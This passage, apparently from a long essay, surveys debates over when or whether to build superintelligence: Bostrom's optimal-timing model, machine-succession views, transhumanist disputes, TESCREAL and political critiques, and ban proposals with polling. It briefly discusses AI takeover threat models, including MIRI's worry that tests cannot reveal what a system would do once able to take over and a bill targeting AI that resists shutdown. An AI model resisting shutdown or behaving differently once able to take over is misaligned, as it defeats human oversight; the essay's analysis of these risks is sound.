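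Risk aversion makes less difference, but Bostrom assumes only a mild form of it, based on health economists' studies of how people value longer lives. With his figure, a person would accept a 40% chance of dying immediately in return for doubling their remaining life if they survived, which many people would surely refuse.

Bostrom also assumes that superintelligence will cure ageing if it doesn't kill everyone. If it did so in only one in ten of the cases where people survive, and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the 97% limit would fall to 77%. His calculation also leaves out outcomes that could be worse than death, because its worst case is zero further years of life. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter worried that a few powerful people might use the AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

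### How long to wait

In practice people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall at a steady rate r. If m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the chance afterwards (1/1,400), life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

For example, if the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. At that level, another year of research would cut the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and an immediate launch would have had an 81% chance of saving them, so the expected loss from waiting would be about equal to the gain.

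| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

One waiting time in the paper appears to be a copying error. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4. This doesn't affect his conclusions.

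With 3% discounting, the wait in the middle of the table rises from 9.4 years to 11.3, which is close to what some of Bostrom's opponents want. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, an 11-year delay if it would otherwise arrive in 2029. A person could therefore accept Bostrom's method and still support a long delay if they thought the risk was about 50% and that research would reduce it fairly steadily.

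### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He advises developers to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls by 70% a year for about four months, by 25% a year for the next twelve, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about four months if the risk today is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%, though in the second case the risk at launch is still about 15%.

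If developers could also choose when AGI arrives, the results would be more extreme. If the risk today were 20%, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately, pause for 16 months and then launch. This would bring the launch forward by four years but raise the risk at launch from about 8% to 10.5%. The extra risk amounts to about 180 million expected deaths, fewer than the roughly 250 million people who would die in four years at today's death rate.

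The 70% figure is only an illustration. If MIRI is right that tests can't show what a system would do once it could take over, access to the real system might teach researchers much less than Bostrom hopes. In that case, waiting to pause until the system exists would have no special advantage.

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it. He finds it more attractive for a leading company to slow down voluntarily until its rivals catch up, but notes that the leading companies are only months apart, so such a pause would be short.

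He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. But Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, and calls this position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

### Who agreed to the surgery

The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Bostrom's analysis treats humanity as a patient whose wishes don't count. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, even for an operation that would lengthen the patient's expected life. Bostrom replies that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a company that launches superintelligence exposes more than eight billion people to those risks, including everyone who would have refused.

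Many people might refuse. Another commenter pointed out that large numbers of people, religious or not, find the idea of biological immortality repellent. They would be risking their lives for something they don't want. Altman once said that if he weren't involved in AI himself, he would ask why these people get to decide what happens to him, according to a remark quoted by Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

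A ban would also be imposed without the consent of people who would gladly take the gamble, some of whom would die of old age instead. Most people, though, see a difference between failing to provide a cure and exposing someone to a new danger. Governments allow activities that put unwilling people at risk, such as driving, but those risks are far smaller than 15%.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch of superintelligence, since they have less to lose and may not be able to wait. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date moves earlier still. Bostrom may be right about these people's interests, but nobody has asked them whether they agree. Häggström, who is 58, doesn't see his own interests this way and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

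### People who do not exist yet

All these calculations use a person-affecting view, in which only the interests of existing people count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started instead from the total good in the universe, including the lives of people who might exist one day.

He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Every second of delay in settling these galaxies would therefore prevent more than ten trillion potential lives. If simulated minds count too, the figure is about 10²⁹ lives a second.

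Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to strongly favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would waste all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about that length.

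Bostrom has set out two views that lead to very different conclusions about the same choice. On the person-affecting view, launching four years earlier was worth more than two percentage points of added risk. By the standard of *Astronomical Waste*, avoiding that much added risk would justify a delay of more than 20 million years.

A compromise that gives future people only a little weight is hard to find. Even if each of those 10²³ people counted for only a billionth as much as a person alive today, together they would count for more than ten thousand times as much as everyone now alive. Avoiding this result requires either rejecting this way of adding up lives or heavily discounting the distant future.

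Even on the total view, safety doesn't justify waiting forever. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. Never building superintelligence might also mean never settling the galaxies, which Bostrom would count as an existential disaster. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching with the danger of waiting and finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish actors should accept more risk, so a new safety technique could backfire by leading them to launch sooner.

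Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* already noted in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive should put more weight on speed, so he has not simply changed his mind since then. In the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion, he says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view "all-things-considered", but thinks it could be part of a more complex and plausible view.

Critics there doubted that it deserves even that much. One asked readers to imagine that everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Most politicians would call this a catastrophe, although on a strict person-affecting view nothing very bad would have happened. The same critic argued that, by this reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on any slim chance of immortality, and that humanity might then have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments give little weight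 to people in the distant future. He is probably right, but governments can do that and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

Better medicine could ease the conflict between speed and safety. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might prefer to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, since most of them would live to see it. One commenter complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. That is a serious gap, because specialised AI might slow ageing without the risks of superintelligence.

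### Letting machines take over

A future in which machines replace humanity is a failure on the person-affecting view, because everyone now alive would be dead, but it could be a success on the total view if the machines' lives were good. Bostrom's larger estimate in *Astronomical Waste* is already a count of simulated minds.

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed such a future. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* and in later work, he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He thought people should give these machines every advantage, then step aside once humans could no longer contribute. Parents can love an adopted child who shares none of their genes, so caring only about biological successors may seem like prejudice.

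Richard Sutton argues that machines will inevitably take over from humans because no single authority governs humanity, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. Even if every step is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome the takeover. Sutton also asks people to take pride in what they have created, but whether they should depends on what the machines are like.

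The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella deals with this problem by requiring that a superintelligence be a "worthy successor", so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. It would have to be conscious and keep discovering new kinds of value.

A powerful machine would not necessarily meet this standard. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips uses people's atoms as raw material. It would be a successor, but the future it created would contain almost nothing of value. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also warned of "a Disneyland without children", a technologically brilliant civilisation with nobody conscious in it.

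There is no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Kurzweil expects people to start treating AI as conscious whether or not science can prove that it is. The transhumanist who wrote the article finds this encouraging and calls AIs "our mind children". But treating AI as conscious without proof could lead people to hand the future to machines that feel nothing.

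If machines can have valuable lives, that is a reason to create some of them. But even worthy successors would have to replace people only if there were no room for both, which seems unlikely in a supercluster with 10¹³ stars.

Some powerful people have made remarks that sound sympathetic to replacement. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one, and Gary Marcus took Musk to mean that he was ready to replace humans with machines. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes a 2025 interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time when a journalist asked whether the human race should survive. He eventually said yes, then added that he wanted technology to transform people radically. Transforming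 people is a different aim from replacing them, though the two may be hard to separate.

### Transhumanists who disagree

In January 2026 Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all veterans of the Extropians mailing list, debated AI online. More argued that not using AGI is dangerous too, because everyone is dying of old age and AGI could help. Yudkowsky, who once promoted superintelligence, replied that a superintelligence built with today's opaque methods would kill everyone.

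Mindplex reports that the other participants favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards, while Yudkowsky thought only near-perfect safety would be enough. He wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would count the treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war. Others suggested building defences, such as vaccines against engineered diseases, instead of trying to control everything. Such defences work best when an attack leaves enough people alive to respond, and Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence's attack would.

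Vita-More remarked that the four were good people who had known each other for decades and still weren't aligned. But they may disagree more about risk than about values. Bostrom says Yudkowsky and Nate Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically enhanced geniuses have worked out how to build it safely. Under Bostrom's basic model, waiting for decades is also better if the risk starts at 95% or more and falls by only 1% a year.

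Zoltan Istvan, who founded a transhumanist political party, has moved closer to Yudkowsky's position. In Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman* (2018), he encouraged people to shed their biological limits and become "technological gods". He later ran for governor of California and told the podcaster Liron Shapira that as governor he would look for every possible way to stop superintelligence. He still supports less powerful AI, and BeInCrypto reports that he expects science to reverse ageing fairly soon. If he is right, people have much less reason to risk building superintelligence, because they could live long enough to wait for a safer version.

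Ben Goertzel, whom Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans* describes as chair of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, wants to build AGI even faster. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he argues for decentralised development and expects superintelligence to benefit humanity. He and Bostrom have disagreed about control for years. In a 2015 review, Goertzel said Bostrom wanted advanced AI heavily regulated, perhaps with only a small group of government-approved researchers allowed to work on it. Bostrom now worries more about pauses going wrong, but his plan still depends on someone being able to stop just before deployment. That would be much harder under the decentralised development Goertzel wants, because every group with a working AGI would have to agree to wait.

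## Objections to AGI as a goal

Transhumanists disagree about when to build superintelligence and how carefully, but most want it eventually. Other people object to the goal itself. Some say it grew out of eugenics, mainly serves the companies pursuing it, or is too vague to guide research. Others think it threatens human dignity, or that nobody should build superintelligence without the public's consent.

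### Roots in eugenics

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL. The first is transhumanism. Extropianism was Max More's version of it, singularitarianism centres on the intelligence explosion, and cosmism adds plans to settle and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism is Eliezer Yudkowsky's community for improving human reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

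*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, argues that the values behind AGI are rooted in twentieth-century British and American eugenics. Gebru and Torres say that, as a result, prejudices about race, class, sex and disability are still widespread among the people building AGI.

As part of their evidence, they trace transhumanism back to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to control who had children so that traits they valued would become more common over generations. Globaia notes that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", headed the British Eugenics Society. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a Truthdig conversation with Gebru, Torres describes a second wave of eugenics that followed the invention of genetic engineering in the 1970s. Its supporters hoped to alter people directly, and transhumanists asked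 why anyone should stop at the best possible human.

The rest of the evidence is about people. Nick Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI", also wrote a cosmist manifesto, and Gebru was struck by how openly he said he wanted AGI in order to create posthumans. Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a notorious book about intelligence, class and race. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on this critique, arguing that the "humanity" AI safety advocates promise to save in practice excludes Black and other marginalised people.

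In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cost lives, share several unusual assumptions, including that human minds are not special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared a whole ideology. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

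Torres replies that optimists and pessimists about AGI want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That may be true of Yudkowsky and Andreessen, but they want different government policies because of this difference. Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky is therefore much closer to Torres than to Andreessen on whether to build AGI now, so the TESCREAL label is a poor guide to someone's views on AI policy.

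An idea's origin is also a poor way to judge it, since most ideas have something embarrassing in their history. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", pioneered the statistics of correlation, and correlation still works. The goal of AGI has other origins too, since the Dartmouth proposal aimed at general intelligence in 1955, decades before the Extropians. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own talk of techno-utopian religion to theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century.

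Knowing where an idea came from can still help people find hidden value judgements in it. For example, someone who borrows Bostrom's term "existential risk" may not notice that his definition counts never becoming posthuman as a disaster. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) recommends separating the general concept of AI safety from the particular version that Gebru and Torres attack, so that people can keep the concept while arguing about that version.

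The origins of a belief also matter to people who hold it only because everyone around them does. Learning that a small circle promoted AGI as the field's goal gives a researcher reason to reconsider if they had simply assumed it was the natural aim, but not if they had worked through MIRI's argument and found it sound.

### Money, power and attention

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence is more "a strategy for power" than a warning. Investors may stop asking when a company will make a profit if they believe it is building humanity's last invention. An arrival date five to 20 years away is near enough to justify huge spending, but it also lets companies put off accountability.

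The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, as does the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses two essays that present AGI as the next stage of human history. This framing makes decisions by particular firms and investors look like something nobody chose, and makes opposition look pointless.

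O'Sullivan's best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 because it doubted his candour. After staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them, Altman returned and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company put profits before its mission as soon as the two conflicted. The reported agreement that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits also supports him, because it made AGI a commercial term.

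All this is a good reason to discount what executives say about their own products, but a weaker reason to dismiss the idea of superintelligence, because many people who take it seriously have the opposite interest. MIRI's leaders, for example, want governments to stop the industry. Forecasts also haven't always stayed at the convenient distance that O'Sullivan describes. In all three AI Impacts surveys, the average forecast put machines that can do every task more than 20 years away.

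O'Sullivan also claims that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices direct their movements and content moderators who view abuse all day. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They remained more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

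American polls fit this result. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but more people worried most about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). Any executives who present themselves as humanity's guardians are unlikely to persuade many people, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

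But O'Sullivan is mostly writing about governments, funders and researchers. A person can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but a legislative committee has limited time to divide between them. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are therefore evidence against the claim about public opinion, but not against the claim about budgets and careers.

O'Sullivan's evidence about governments is mixed. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act, but the order also covered civil rights and labour, and much of the Act regulates present uses such as hiring and policing. President Trump had also revoked the order eleven months before the essay appeared. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce is a better example, because its work centred on extreme risks. None of these cases shows that a government would have done more about present harms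 if it had worried less about future ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concerns about AI tend to reinforce each other. O'Sullivan's proposals suggest how this could happen. He would consider requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research, both of which someone who fears extinction could support.

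### A vague target for research

A goal can be a poor one for scientists even if nobody profits from it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | OpenAI's public and reported private definitions of AGI |
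| Supercharging bad science | Vague claims are hard to refute | Crediting a model with "imagination" because it links objects to their visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat value judgements as technical matters | Formal measures of "universal intelligence" |
| Goal lottery | Money, status or luck selects the goal | Chasing top scores on benchmarks |
| Generality debt | Researchers put off deciding what a system is for | At least eight meanings of "generality" |
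| Normalized exclusion | Few people have a say in the goal | Top universities have a fraction of companies' computing power |

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, one used both to describe and to evaluate, like "cruel". Calling some abilities intelligent implies that they are worth having. A definition of AGI that counts only paid work, for instance, leaves out how well a system comforts a grieving person.

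Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They concede that AGI may only need a better definition, such as a scale of levels like the one for self-driving cars. But they argue that people mostly value AGI as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the term is now too closely associated with hype for any definition to fix.

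Critics are right that the field does not share a goal, even though some definitions of AGI are exact. Clerk, the imaginary system that does desk work, clearly counts as AGI under LEAP's definition and clearly doesn't under Metaculus's tests. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, who says the excitement about AGI makes him suspicious, also finds its definitions "all over the map" (Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*).

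A vague goal like AGI does not have to make for bad science. Medicine aims at health, which is just as vague and as full of value judgements, but a drug trial measures something definite, such as blood pressure. AI researchers can measure definite things too, as long as they don't present a higher test score as a measured step towards AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is morally better than AGI but at least as vague.

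Results since their paper support both sides. General-purpose models have contributed to specific scientific results, such as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. But that proof also depended on Lean and Mathlib, which people built for the narrower purpose of checking mathematics. A field that put all its money into general models would have fewer such tools.

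In the abstract of their paper, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety because it is undefined. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it will carry, but a system meant for every purpose has no normal operating conditions. Companies can still test a particular model for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but they can't test everything it might do. MIRI, which agrees with Gebru and Torres on little else, also doubts, for its own reasons, that tests can show a superintelligence to be safe.

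### Human dignity

Objections based on human dignity apply even if the goal is clear and nobody is exploiting it. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several thinkers to name the world's most dangerous idea, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. He argued that equal rights depend on the belief that all people share a human essence that matters more than differences in beauty, intelligence or skin colour. If some people turned themselves into something superior, they might claim superior rights.

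Bostrom replied to Fukuyama in a 2005 essay that posthumans could have dignity too, and that societies already give equal rights to people with very different abilities. His reply shows that equality could survive, but the way powerful groups have treated weaker ones in the past gives reason to doubt that it would. Fukuyama's argument is mainly about enhancing people. It applies to superintelligent machines only if they claim rights or give their owners great power over everyone else.

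In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI. It argues that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, with a body, relationships and a desire for truth, so AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it. The note also says that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God and does not depend on skill or achievement, and it warns against turning to AI as a substitute for God.

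Its account of intelligence doesn't show that machines will perform badly, any more than Searle's Chinese room does. Its account of worth is more useful, and many people who don't believe in God would accept it. If a person's worth does not depend on ability, a machine's greater ability does not justify replacing people, which directly answers those who think humanity should step aside for more capable successors. But by the same reasoning, building a superintelligence would not in itself make anyone worth less, so the argument rules out certain uses of superintelligence more clearly than it rules out building one.

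### Calls for a ban

Most people who make the objections about eugenics, money or vagueness also doubt that AGI is feasible. O'Sullivan, for example, calls research on when AGI will arrive "speculative fiction". People who call for a ban on superintelligence usually believe that companies could build it, perhaps soon. The two groups are suspicious of each other because critics may think that supporters of a ban believe company hype, while supporters may think that critics are ignoring the danger. But someone can doubt that AGI is feasible and still support a ban. Torres doubts the science but wants a moratorium, and stopping the largest AI projects would also stop much of the spending and concentration of power that O'Sullivan dislikes.

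In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". Even a superintelligence that experts considered safe would therefore need the public's consent, whereas in Bostrom's surgery argument a sufficiently good chance of a longer life can justify going ahead.

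In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress, which had not become law by early December. According to Common Dreams, the bill would ban AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules.

The vagueness that troubles scientists is a bigger problem in a criminal law, because a company has to know in advance whether its next model is legal. A ban on superintelligence alone may come too late, since nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, but a ban that also covers the steps towards it may outlaw useful systems. The magazine *Reason* objected in November 2026 that the bill, which also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, would criminalise AI that already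 exists.

### What the public wants

Few polls ask about superintelligence itself. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on one that did. In it, the communications firm Bryson Gillette defined superintelligence for voters as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", giving science, strategy and persuasion as examples. The table compares the answers with those from other American polls, including one covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) and one in Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*.

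| Pollster | People asked | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters, September 2026 | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters, 2026 | Agree with a proposal to pause AI development until guardrails exist and ban superintelligence | Over two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, September 2026 | US companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% |
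| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same adults | US companies should slow down | 47% |
| AP-NORC | Adults, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Future of Life Institute | Adults, 2025 | Support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |

The share who want to stop is more than twice as high in the last row as in Quinnipiac's poll, probably in part because the polls offered different options. Quinnipiac made people choose one of four answers, and many who might have accepted a pause preferred a slowdown. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% also supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two figures add up to 137%, so unless the questions went to different people, at least 37% supported both. The Data for Progress question combines a pause with a ban, so someone who likes only one of them has no good answer.

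People tend to choose a middle option when pollsters offer one. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, most of whom preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. These findings are compatible with the Bryson Gillette result, because people can want better versions of today's AI without wanting companies to build something smarter than everyone.

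Opposition of 58% is far from the strong public buy-in that the Statement requires. But these polls covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people a superintelligence would affect. They also don't show what people would think if the Statement's safety condition were met. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, and some of them might change their minds if scientists agreed that people could control it.
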